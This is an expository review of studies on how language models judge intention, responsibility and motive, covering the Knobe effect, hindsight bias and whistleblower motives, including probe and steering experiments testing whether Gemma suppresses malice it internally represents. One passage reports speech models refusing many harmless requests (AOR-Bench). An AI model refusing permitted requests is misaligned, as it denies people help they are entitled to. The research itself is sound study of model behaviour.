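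The patients in these stories also harm themselves, and judging a smoker who damages his own kidneys is different from judging someone who poisons a friend. Nobody in the stories intends harm. The stories contrast patients who knew they were taking a risk with patients who didn't, a narrower difference than that between murder and accident.

### Responsible, but not penalised

The same study also found that a model's judgement about responsibility need not determine what it does next. In a related set of stories, people and models gave nearly identical average ratings of B's responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour, at 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. On whether B was responsible for the disease and for being denied a kidney, models that reasoned first stayed close to people, while the others gave lower ratings. Models were also less likely than people to say that missing out on the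 kidney was B's "fault".

Hosseini and colleagues then asked who should get the kidney. The options were A, B or a random choice.

| | Gave the kidney to A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% |

Most configurations chose randomly nearly every time, but Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to A. GPT-5.4-mini gave it to B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

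The models rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour 5.6 on a seven-point scale of unfairness, while people rated it 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that held B highly responsible but still chose randomly. In most of it, the models acknowledged B's responsibility but set it aside in the name of fairness or equal treatment, so they had not simply forgotten their earlier answers. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made no difference, and neither did asking the allocation question on its own.

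Training that penalises answers which look discriminatory may have encouraged the models' preference for choosing at random. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because the models' answers included arguments that the random choice was fair, and reasoning strengthened the preference. But training could also have taught the models to reason in terms of fairness, so this evidence is not decisive. The random choice is not a mistake, because there is no consensus that a patient's past behaviour should decide who gets a kidney.

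Researchers can't infer what knowledge or intent a model attributes to someone who causes accidental harm from the penalty it recommends. A model that gives Grace the same sentence for poisoning her friend deliberately and by accident may have missed the difference, or it may have treated the difference as irrelevant to the sentence. The kidney study could separate these possibilities only because it used separate questions about responsibility and consequences. Even there, knowledge had some influence on the decision. Models without reasoning gave the kidney to A in 37.4% of cases when B had known about the risk, but in only 12.6% when B could not have known.

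## Does a bad outcome make models see more intention?

Most language models tested show the Knobe effect, as people do. They judge a foreseen side effect to be more intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. In the open models where researchers could compare versions, this tendency appeared almost entirely after fine-tuning. Some models also judge a disaster to be more foreseeable when told that it happened, and this shift is larger than it is in people. The evidence comes mainly from models released between 2022 and 2024.

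### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe published the best-known demonstration that people see more intention when a side effect is bad. In his story, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally.

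Knobe's study had only 78 participants, but Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies, found the same pattern in about 8,000 people.

In both versions, the chairman knows what will happen but wants only the profit. By the definition Cushman takes as standard, he causes neither side effect intentionally, because he wants neither. Most people who read about the harm still call it intentional, even though they understand what he knew.

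Many philosophers, including Markus Kneer, regard the effect as a bias. On their view, "intentionally" describes a state of mind, and the chairman's is the same in both stories, so readers must be letting their disapproval of him affect their answer to a factual question. Knobe has argued that moral judgment is part of how the ordinary concept of intentional action works. One can also defend the usual answers on the grounds that the chairman who harms the environment overrode a reason to stop, whereas the chairman who helps it had no such reason to override.

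This dispute affects how we should score a model. If the effect is a bias, a model that exhibits it is reproducing a human error, but if it is part of the concept of intention, a model that doesn't exhibit it is using an English word incorrectly. The test can measure whether a model's answers resemble people's, but there is no agreement on which answers are correct.

*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) uses the chairman story as evidence for a broader theory that people who see suffering infer that someone intended it. The story can't establish this, because the chairman hears about the harm in advance. If the vice-president had mentioned only the profits, people should still call the harm more intentional than the help if suffering alone makes them infer intention, but the difference should disappear if they are reacting to the ignored warning.

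### Models that never disagree with themselves

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave both versions to GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and the largest chat version of Llama 2, and collected 100 responses from each. Each model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and then answered whether he acted intentionally.

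GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never said this of the help. Llama 2 also called the harm intentional more often than the help, but less consistently. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 1.00 for the first three models and 0.39 for Llama 2. It was 0.59 in Knobe's original data, so Llama 2 distinguished the two stories less sharply than people did.

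The percentages for people and models measure different things, so the other three models' results don't necessarily show a stronger version of the human tendency. Knobe's 82% means that about one reader in five disagreed with the majority, while GPT-4's 100% means that one model gave the same answer every time. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% and 0%, even if its training data contained the human mixture of opinions. Almeida and colleagues also attribute part of the exaggeration to reduced variation in the answers. They raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2, above the default of 1, to get a wider range of answers, but GPT-4 still gave only one.

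The blame ratings suggest that the models' answers about intention did not simply follow from how strongly they blamed or praised the chairman. Claude 2.1 separated the two stories perfectly when asked about intention, even though its ratings differed much less between the stories than the other models' did, and it gave the helpful chairman exactly 3 out of 6 every time.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, had found the same lack of variation in an earlier model, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). They ran 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies about 1,000 times each. In six studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which ruled out the planned analysis for those studies. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion about as uniformly as people would answer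 2 + 2.

The chairman story was one of the six. Park and colleagues report how much blame or praise GPT-3.5 gave him on a seven-point scale, not whether it called his act intentional. GPT-3.5 gave the harmful chairman the maximum blame in all 520 runs, and the helpful chairman the maximum praise in 99.2% of another 520. In Many Labs 2, people's ratings averaged 6.03 for blame and 2.54 for praise. GPT-3.5 therefore seemed to lack the human tendency to blame the harmful chairman more than they praise the helpful one.

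Then the researchers listed the options in reverse order. GPT-3.5 still gave the maximum blame in 93.7% of runs, but it now gave the helpful chairman no praise in 96.3%. Its average ratings became about 6.6 for blame and 1.2 for praise, a larger asymmetry than people show. The praise ratings had depended on which option came last, while the blame ratings mostly reflected the story. An answer that a model repeats a thousand times can therefore still depend on how the question is presented, so researchers need to vary the wording as well as repeat the question.

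Another of the 14 studies asked directly about intention. Participants read about a director who encouraged either gay or straight kissing, and rated how intentional the encouragement was. The original study, with 44 people, found higher ratings for gay kissing, which the researchers took as a sign of disapproval. Many Labs 2 found no difference among 7,117 people. GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings for straight kissing, averaging 5.59 compared with 4.45 for gay kissing. By the original researchers' reasoning, GPT-3.5 disapproved more of straight kissing, but that reasoning is doubtful because the effect did not replicate in people.

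### Before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of open models to find out when the asymmetry appears.

One experiment used 80 short scenarios from a 2015 study of people, 40 with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies, and he doesn't care about its effect on them. The model rates whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional). Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of participants in the 2015 study, at temperatures drawn at random between 0.85 and 1.15.

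The researchers measured the Knobe effect by subtracting the mean rating for good side effects from the mean rating for bad ones. A model that averages 8 for bad side effects and 6 for good ones has a gap of 2.

| | Pretrained: bad | Pretrained: good | Gap | Fine-tuned: bad | Fine-tuned: good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
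| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people in an earlier study rated 20 of the same scenarios. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues treat this gap as a rough reference point because the sample was small and covered only a quarter of the scenarios. Only the two larger Gemma models clearly exceed it. The Llama and Mistral models have about half the human gap, so these results don't show that fine-tuned models generally exaggerate the effect.

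The gap grows with model size among the Gemma models but not between the two Llama models. The statistical tests on the 283 repetitions can show that a model's average ratings differ by more than chance on these scenarios, but more repetitions don't show whether the result would hold for new scenarios.

The fine-tuned models also differ from people in how they rate good side effects, which the gap alone doesn't show. People rated good side effects below the middle of the scale, but Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma 2 9B rated them above 6. These models may treat knowing about an outcome as nearly enough for intending it, and then raise the rating when the outcome is bad. Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, rated good side effects lower after fine-tuning and bad ones much higher.

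Raimondi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning strengthens an asymmetry that was present but suppressed in the pretrained models. They suggest that pretraining rewards a model for predicting all kinds of text, while fine-tuning rewards it for giving consistent evaluations that people like.

The gaps before fine-tuning may be small because a pretrained model simply continues the prompt with a plausible number that has little to do with the story. Picking numbers from 0 to 10 at random would also give a gap of about zero. To rule this out, the researchers could add scenarios with obvious answers, such as a man who pushes his rival off a roof and a man who trips over a cat and knocks someone down. If a pretrained model rated the push as far more intentional than the trip but still had no Knobe gap, fine-tuning would be the likely source of the asymmetry. If it rated both at 5, fine-tuning might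 only have taught it to do the task.

Raimondi and colleagues' comparison also can't identify which part of fine-tuning is responsible. Developers usually train a model on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers, and either or both could matter.

### What layer patching can locate

The researchers next tried to find the effect inside the fine-tuned models. These models pass text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds its own results. The values at a particular point are the model's activations. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions have the same structure, so researchers can copy activations from one to the other. Raimondi and colleagues call their procedure layer patching:

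1. Run a scenario through the pretrained model and save the activations after a chosen layer, say layer 15.
2. Run the same scenario through the fine-tuned model, and replace its activations after layer 15 with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation, and record the rating.
4. Repeat this for all 80 scenarios, calculate the gap, and then start again with another layer.

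Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of middle-to-late layers and that patching one critical layer is enough to remove it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the procedure changes far more than one layer. Layer 16 receives only the output of layer 15, so overwriting that output discards everything the first 15 fine-tuned layers computed. The patched model is in effect 15 pretrained layers followed by 17 fine-tuned ones. A patch after the last layer would leave almost nothing of the fine-tuned model, and the gap would return to roughly its pretrained size. Some patch was therefore likely to produce a small gap even if the effect depended on changes spread across many layers.

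The difference between neighbouring patches is more informative. Patching after layer 14 and after layer 15 produces hybrids that differ only in whether layer 15 is pretrained or fine-tuned. If the gap drops suddenly between them, fine-tuning layer 15 matters a great deal, at least in that combination. If the gap shrinks a little at every step, no single layer is responsible. The lowest gap over all layers, which the researchers emphasise, can't distinguish these cases.

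The patched Llama that Raimondi and colleagues used to check for damage to other abilities also fits poorly with a bias located in the middle-to-late layers. They patched it after layer 11, where the gap was already low. The patched model keeps about two-thirds of the fine-tuned layers, including all the late ones, but hardly shows the effect. The late layers therefore can't produce the effect without a contribution from the fine-tuned early layers. Raimondi and colleagues did find that activations for bad and good scenarios differed most in the middle-to-late layers of the fine-tuned models. Both findings could be true if the early layers begin a computation whose results become visible later.

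The patched gaps are also smaller than those in the pretrained models (0.24 for Llama and 0.51 for Gemma), so patching did more than restore the earlier behaviour. But a patched model that gave every scenario the same rating would also have a gap of zero. The researchers would therefore need to show that the patched models still give sensible ratings, for instance for the push and the fall.

Raimondi and colleagues do show that the patched models still work on general tests, with average losses of around one percentage point. But the averages hide larger changes. Mistral fell from 55.9% to 46.1% on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, all three patched models ended up closer to the pretrained version than to the fine-tuned one:

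| MMLU accuracy | Pretrained | Patched | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 59.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 69.7% | 71.9% |

We would expect this result if the patch undoes much of the fine-tuning, whether helpful or harmful, and removes the Knobe effect along with it. The experiment supports the claim that the effect depends on changes made during fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the effect is a separate component that someone could remove without changing other behavior.

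### Judging foresight after a disaster

The chairman knew what would happen. In other cases nobody knows the outcome in advance, and a bad one can change people's opinion of what someone should have expected. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń studied how this hindsight bias affects blame.

In the story, Ms. Russel grows strawberries and houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection since then, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. People judge how likely the flood was, whether she had good reason to expect none, whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence),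 and how much blame and punishment she deserves.

Ms. Russel makes the same decision with the same information in both endings, but people judge her more harshly after the flood. Philosophers call this moral luck, because the judgment depends on something outside her control. Kneer and Skoczeń's analysis suggests that the flood makes people think she had less reason to feel safe, so they find her more negligent and therefore blame her more.

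They have a good argument for calling this a bias. When the same people see both endings, the difference shrinks greatly for likelihood and negligence, which suggests that people don't believe the outcome should affect those judgments. But they still think the deadly ending deserves more punishment. A similar comparison could help with the dispute about the chairman by showing whether people who read both of his stories still give different answers.

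Almeida and colleagues gave two of these experiments to their four models. In one, a model estimated the risk before learning how the story ended, and its estimate stayed in the prompt when it answered the later questions. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six judgments still differed between the endings. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers) ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, while the largest in people was 0.83.

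Low variation again explains part of this. The models' answers were on average about half as spread out as people's, which by itself would double *d*. That could account for the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest, which was seven times the human maximum. The largest came from Claude 2.1's answers on whether Ms. Russel had good reason to expect no flood.

Some of these results rest on few answers. Only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 responses were usable, and its judgments of recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment did not clearly differ between endings. Llama 2 gave 54 usable responses, but its risk estimates differed between the two groups even before the ending was shown, so the outcome can't have caused that difference. It may be chance, or discarding responses may have made the two groups no longer comparable.

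In the other experiment, each model saw both endings before answering. GPT-4's judgments of likelihood, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the endings, and it put the likelihood of a flood at 50% for both in all 99 usable responses. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the deaths. This looks like the human pattern, although a model that sees the same question twice in one prompt may simply repeat its first number. The outcome's effects on Claude 2.1's judgments of recklessness and negligence shrank but stayed large, at 1.92 and 1.73. Its effects on Llama 2's judgments mostly grew, so showing a model both outcomes does not reliably remove outcome bias.

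### Known side effects and honest mistakes

The Knobe effect probably won't make a model take Lisa's remark about the curtains for a deliberate insult, because Lisa doesn't know whose taste she is criticising, while the chairman and Bill both know what they are about to cause. A model could call every foreseen harm intentional and still excuse everyone who acted in ignorance, as some models seem to do in the kidney stories.

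The effect makes "Did he do it intentionally?" an ambiguous question when the person knew the bad outcome would follow. If a model answers "yes" about Bill, the answer may mean that he wanted the babies to die, or only that he knew they would and should have stopped. A reader could easily assume the first meaning. The ambiguity would go away if the model were asked separately whether Bill knew the babies would die, whether he wanted them to, and whether he accepted their deaths as a side effect.

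Hindsight is a greater danger to people who make honest mistakes. Suppose Grace gives her friend the white powder, believing it is sugar, and her friend dies. A model may recognise that she meant no harm but judge her negligent for not checking because her friend died, even though she knew no more than she would have if her friend had lived. A test that only covers whether Grace intended to kill would miss this error. To detect it, a test would have to compare how careless the model judges her to be when the powder is poison and when it is sugar, while keeping her reasons for believing it was sugar the same.

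### Newer models

Researchers have given Knobe's stories to more recent models, but the main published scores don't show the results for those stories separately. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments for ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The models play the participants, and the benchmark calculates the probability that their answers and the human data support the same conclusion. Scores range from 0 (certain disagreement) to 1 (certain agreement).

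*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, a later paper by the same team, revised the scoring. The scores for social psychology, which combine Knobe's study with three others, range from 0.41 to 0.68 depending on the model and the role it plays. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.62 without a role, but we can't tell from this whether it reproduced the Knobe effect. If the four studies count equally, it could have reproduced the effect perfectly and averaged 0.49 on the rest, or missed it completely and averaged 0.83. Across all 12 studies, in half of the simulated results, an effect found in people was missing or reversed. We can't assume from GPT-4's results that newer models show the Knobe effect.

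*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a 2025 test of 20 models that included hindsight among 30 biases, and a 2026 study in which knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines. Its own experiment separates a forecast made before the outcome from an attempt to reconstruct that forecast afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore what happened. The same design could show whether a model that has read about the deaths in Ms. Russel's flood can still judge the risk as she faced it.

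## Do models attribute too little malice?

All ten language models tested on a story about a physician who reports a colleague's fraud attributed less malice to the physician than people did. They rated the physician's self-interest and intent to harm lower, and concern for others higher. The Knobe effect works in the opposite direction, increasing attributed intent. The models' ratings don't show that they attribute *too* little malice, because the physician is fictional and the story doesn't reveal a true motive.

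### The physician who reported a colleague

Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for more treatment than patients received. Dr Bauer, a colleague, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, to the authorities or to a national newspaper. Readers then rate 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Three statements cover each of four motives: duty ("to do the right thing"), concern for others ("to help others"), self-interest ("to gain an advantage for themselves") and intent to harm ("to humiliate others").

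*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two samples from an earlier German study, one of 125 people and one of 742. Each model answered as a series of invented people whose ages, genders and student status resembled those in the samples. The table shows the larger sample's average ratings and the range of the five models' averages.

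| | Compliance department: people | Compliance department: models | Newspaper: people | Newspaper: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 5.09 | 5.70 to 6.00 | 3.49 | 5.41 to 5.94 |
| Concern for others | 3.42 | 4.80 to 5.25 | 2.66 | 3.61 to 5.12 |
| Self-interest | 2.56 | 1.58 to 1.97 | 3.68 | 1.77 to 2.32 |
| Intent to harm | 2.13 | 1.08 to 1.42 | 3.74 | 1.40 to 2.21 |

When Dr Bauer went to the compliance department, people on average disagreed that he wanted to harm anyone, and the models disagreed more strongly. Part of that gap may come from the models' tendency to choose ratings at the ends of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave all three duty statements a 6. But this tendency can't explain the results for the newspaper version, where people leaned slightly towards seeing an intent to harm and every model leaned clearly against it.

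The models still ranked Dr Bauer's moral character across the four versions much as people did, so comparing only moral judgments would not have revealed the disagreement about motives.

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) repeated the comparison using Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). The next table shows how much higher or lower each group's ratings were than people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud, averaged over the two samples. Gemma's range for intent to harm also includes the version in which he keeps quiet.

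| | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | Within 0.4, but +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.56 to −1.89 |
| Intent to harm | −0.47 to −0.97 | −0.08 to −1.71 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

The models did not rate everyone more favorably than people did. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.85 points lower than people did. Two of the earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, rated his self-interest above 4.6, compared with 3.28 in the larger human sample. The models seem to distinguish more sharply than people do between someone who does the right thing and someone who doesn't, rather than being charitable in general.

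### Raising malice unprompted

A statement such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others" suggests malice to the reader. To test whether Gemma would mention malice unprompted, Wu and Shi used a similar story about Stephan, who learns that his colleagues at an insurance company have given customers misleading advice. In the earlier German study, 201 people had explained in their own words why Stephan kept quiet or reported it. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

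People mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version. Gemma did so in 0% to 1%.

People could write as much as they liked, but Wu and Shi kept only Gemma's first sentence, which left less room for a secondary motive. This matters in some versions. When Stephan went to the regulator, people's answers contained an average of 1.63 of the four motives, and Gemma's contained 0.58. When he reported internally, the averages were almost equal, at 1.67 and 1.66. But Gemma's answers never mentioned malice in that version, while 11.8% of people's did.

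Lack of variety in models' answers, which also affected their responses about Knobe's chairman, is harder to rule out. A model that keeps giving the most common explanations will never produce one that only one person in ten gives, even if it has no particular tendency to judge whistleblowers favorably.

Gemma was able to give malice as an explanation. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, 55% to 93% of its completions mentioned malice. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left the figure at 0% to 7%. The grudge also raised the figure to 69% when Stephan kept quiet, which is odd because his silence protects the people he resents. Gemma may partly have been repeating a motive that the story had just suggested, whether or not it explained what Stephan did. Nobody tested people on the version with the grudge, so we don't know whether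 they would do the same.

Research on lies has found a similar difference between asking models about deception and not asking. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people judged 59% to 64% of messages true and models judged 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 also did not suspect deception unless asked to judge whether a message was honest. Asking a model directly about motive can therefore make it seem more likely to consider a bad motive than it would be while, say, summarising a complaint.

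### How a linear probe reads a motive

Gemma's low ratings for malice may mean that it infers little malice from the story, or that it infers malice but leaves it out of its ratings because fine-tuning has trained it not to speak ill of someone who reports fraud. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing Gemma's ratings with its internal activity.

We can treat Gemma's activations for a token, after any of its 48 layers, as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. If texts about malicious people tend to produce points on one side of that space and other texts produce points on the other, some direction runs from the second group towards the first. A linear probe is a simple formula that finds such a direction. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means that the text resembles the malicious examples.

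To train the probes, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The background is the same every time, including a recent argument about noise, and only the last sentence changes:

- **Duty:** Tom believes people should respect rules.
- **Concern for others:** he worries about the dog, which is alone all day.
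- **Self-interest:** he hopes to get the tenant's larger flat.
- **Intent to harm:** he wants to get the tenant into trouble after the argument.

The event is the same in all four versions, so a probe can't succeed by learning that telling a landlord about a dog is malicious. The researchers also tested each probe on events it had not seen, and checked that the malice probe did not react to a sentence denying that Tom wanted to cause trouble.

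They then gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer and took two readings just before it produced a rating. The internal reading was the probe's total. The expressed reading was the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability Gemma gave each one. For example, if Gemma gave 1 a probability of 80% and 2 a probability of 20%, the expressed reading would be 1.2.

A probe's total and a rating have different units, so the researchers put both on a common scale using the everyday texts. Texts that state the motive define 1, and texts that state its opposite define 0. They treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. The formula is

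index = (reading − average for opposite texts) / (average for motive texts − average for opposite texts).

Suppose the malice probe averages 4 for malicious texts and −6 for dutiful ones. A story that scores −5 is a tenth of the way from the dutiful average to the malicious one, so its internal index is 0.1. If ratings of malice average 3.5 for the malicious texts and 1.0 for the dutiful ones, a rating of 1.25 also has an index of 0.1, which agrees with the probe.

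### Virtue above the internal reading, malice close to it

Wu and Shi had preregistered that they would use the versions in which Dr Bauer goes to the compliance department or the authorities to decide between the explanations. The table gives the internal reading and then the expressed one.

| | Compliance department | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69, 1.18 | 0.66, 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05, 0.79 | 0.08, 0.75 |
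| Self-interest | −0.11, −0.15 | −0.15, −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10, −0.02 | 0.16, 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, Gemma's ratings and the internal readings were both low and close together. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice and that its ratings reflect this. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were much higher than the internal readings, so they conclude that Gemma amplifies virtue when it answers.

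There is good evidence against the idea that models attribute much more malice internally than they express. When the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so the probe could detect malice in this setting. Giving Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed one by 0.20.

But Gemma may still be suppressing its attributions of malice slightly. The expressed reading for intent to harm was lower than the internal one by 0.12 and 0.15, the direction that suppression predicts. Wu and Shi treat these differences as compatible with zero because the 95% intervals run from −0.12 to 0.06 and from −0.15 to 0.06. But each estimate lies at the lower edge of its own interval, which means that nearly all the random resamples used to compute the interval gave a higher value than the real data did.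 Another standard method, which reflects the resamples around the estimate, would give intervals of about −0.30 to −0.12 and −0.36 to −0.15, both of which exclude zero. A difference of this size corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the rating scale, which is not trivial compared with the gap of 0.47 to 0.97 between Gemma and people.

The result for self-interest has a different weakness, because the probe detected self-interest stated in the story but seems to have missed most of the self-interest that Gemma inferred. When the story made Dr Bauer a rival of Dr Schmitt for a position, Gemma's rating of his self-interest rose by 0.50 on the common scale, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The probe could therefore also miss self-interest that Gemma inferred and suppressed.

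The finding that Gemma amplifies virtue also depends on the probes. Gemma computes its rating from the same internal activity that the probe reads, so whatever makes the rating high must be in that activity. "More than the model represents" can therefore only mean more than appears along the one direction the probe measures. Gemma rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty even higher than it rated Tom's in the version that says Tom respects rules. Perhaps Gemma exaggerates, or perhaps "wanted to do the right thing" fits reporting fraud better than telling on a dog owner, and the probe, trained on stated reasons, doesn't detect the difference.

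Probes for other properties also miss some cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes for truthfulness worked across most kinds of statement but failed on lies told to please the listener.

### Steering Gemma towards malice

A probe can show that a model's activity contains information without showing that the model uses it. Wu and Shi therefore also changed Gemma's activity, a technique called steering. They averaged the activity for the malicious texts, subtracted the average for the dutiful ones, and added a multiple of the difference after layer 33, just before Gemma gave its rating. A multiple of 1 adds the full difference between the two averages.

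At a multiple of 0.88, Gemma's average rating for intent to harm rose from 0.70 points below people's to the same level, and its rating for self-interest rose from 0.89 points below to 0.06 below. When the researchers steered away from duty, the duty rating barely changed until the multiple reached 0.8, then dropped steeply. By the time the duty rating matched people's, the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points below theirs.

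A researcher who can freely adjust a setting can usually make one average match, so the match is weak evidence. The smooth change in the malice ratings is stronger evidence, since random changes of the same size left Gemma unable to answer with a digit at all. The direction affects the rating, at least when researchers shift the model along it.

Steering still did not reproduce what happens when a story supplies a motive. Steering towards malice raised Gemma's rating of concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points above people's, whereas the sentence about resentment lowered the readings for duty and concern. The steering direction also differed from the probe's. In an earlier experiment, pushing along the malice probe's weights hardly changed the ratings until the push was so large that Gemma stopped producing digits. So the steering results don't confirm that the probe reads the information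 Gemma normally uses.

All of the internal evidence comes from one model with 12 billion parameters and one story. The Claude models give similar ratings, but the cause could be different, and outside researchers can't inspect their internal activity to check. The results also don't show whether fine-tuning made Gemma's ratings charitable, because the pretrained version's ratings covered too narrow a range for a useful comparison. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also uses a whistleblower's dilemma, but it studies what models consider right, what they expect people to do and what they choose themselves, rather than how they explain why someone acted.

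### Models that suspect the worst

In other settings, models readily judge people guilty. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge whether people were lying. It believed 71.7% of people who talked about their feelings towards friends, according to the preprint. But when interrogators questioned people about cheating, it judged that more than three-quarters had cheated and lied about it. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic.

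Models that process speech also often refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background. These results are only indirect evidence that models attribute malice to the person asking, since a model can also refuse because the answer might be dangerous.

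These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency in models to think well of people. They fit better with the idea that models rely heavily on what a situation suggests, such as guilt in an interrogation, virtue when someone reports fraud, or revenge when someone holds a grudge. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing the setting while keeping the evidence about motive the same.

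Wu and Shi compare their result with evidence that models idealise people in another way. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, so a 50% chance of $12 beats a certain $5. People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices, when it reasoned step by step, correlated with the rule at 0.94.

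The comparison is limited because assuming that people are rational doesn't mean assuming that their motives are good. A physician who reports a rival to win a promotion may be rational. Liu and colleagues also gave models a task closer to Dr Bauer's story, in which they had to infer someone's preferences from a choice. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, because people also assume that others choose rationally. If models also shared people's assumptions about motives, they should have agreed with people about Dr Bauer.

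### Is the human rating the right standard?

Human ratings are the right standard for researchers who want models to stand in for survey participants, because the aim is to predict what people would answer. But even for this purpose, the ratings can differ between samples. When Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, the smaller sample rated his sense of duty at 4.08 and the larger one at 3.49.

Someone who uses a model to assess a real complaint needs to know the complainant's actual motive, which other people may misjudge. Observers who stayed silent, for example, can think badly of a whistleblower because the whistleblower's courage makes their silence look worse. Wu and Shi note that aggressive children and people with paranoia see hostile intent too readily, so finding more malice does not in itself show better understanding.

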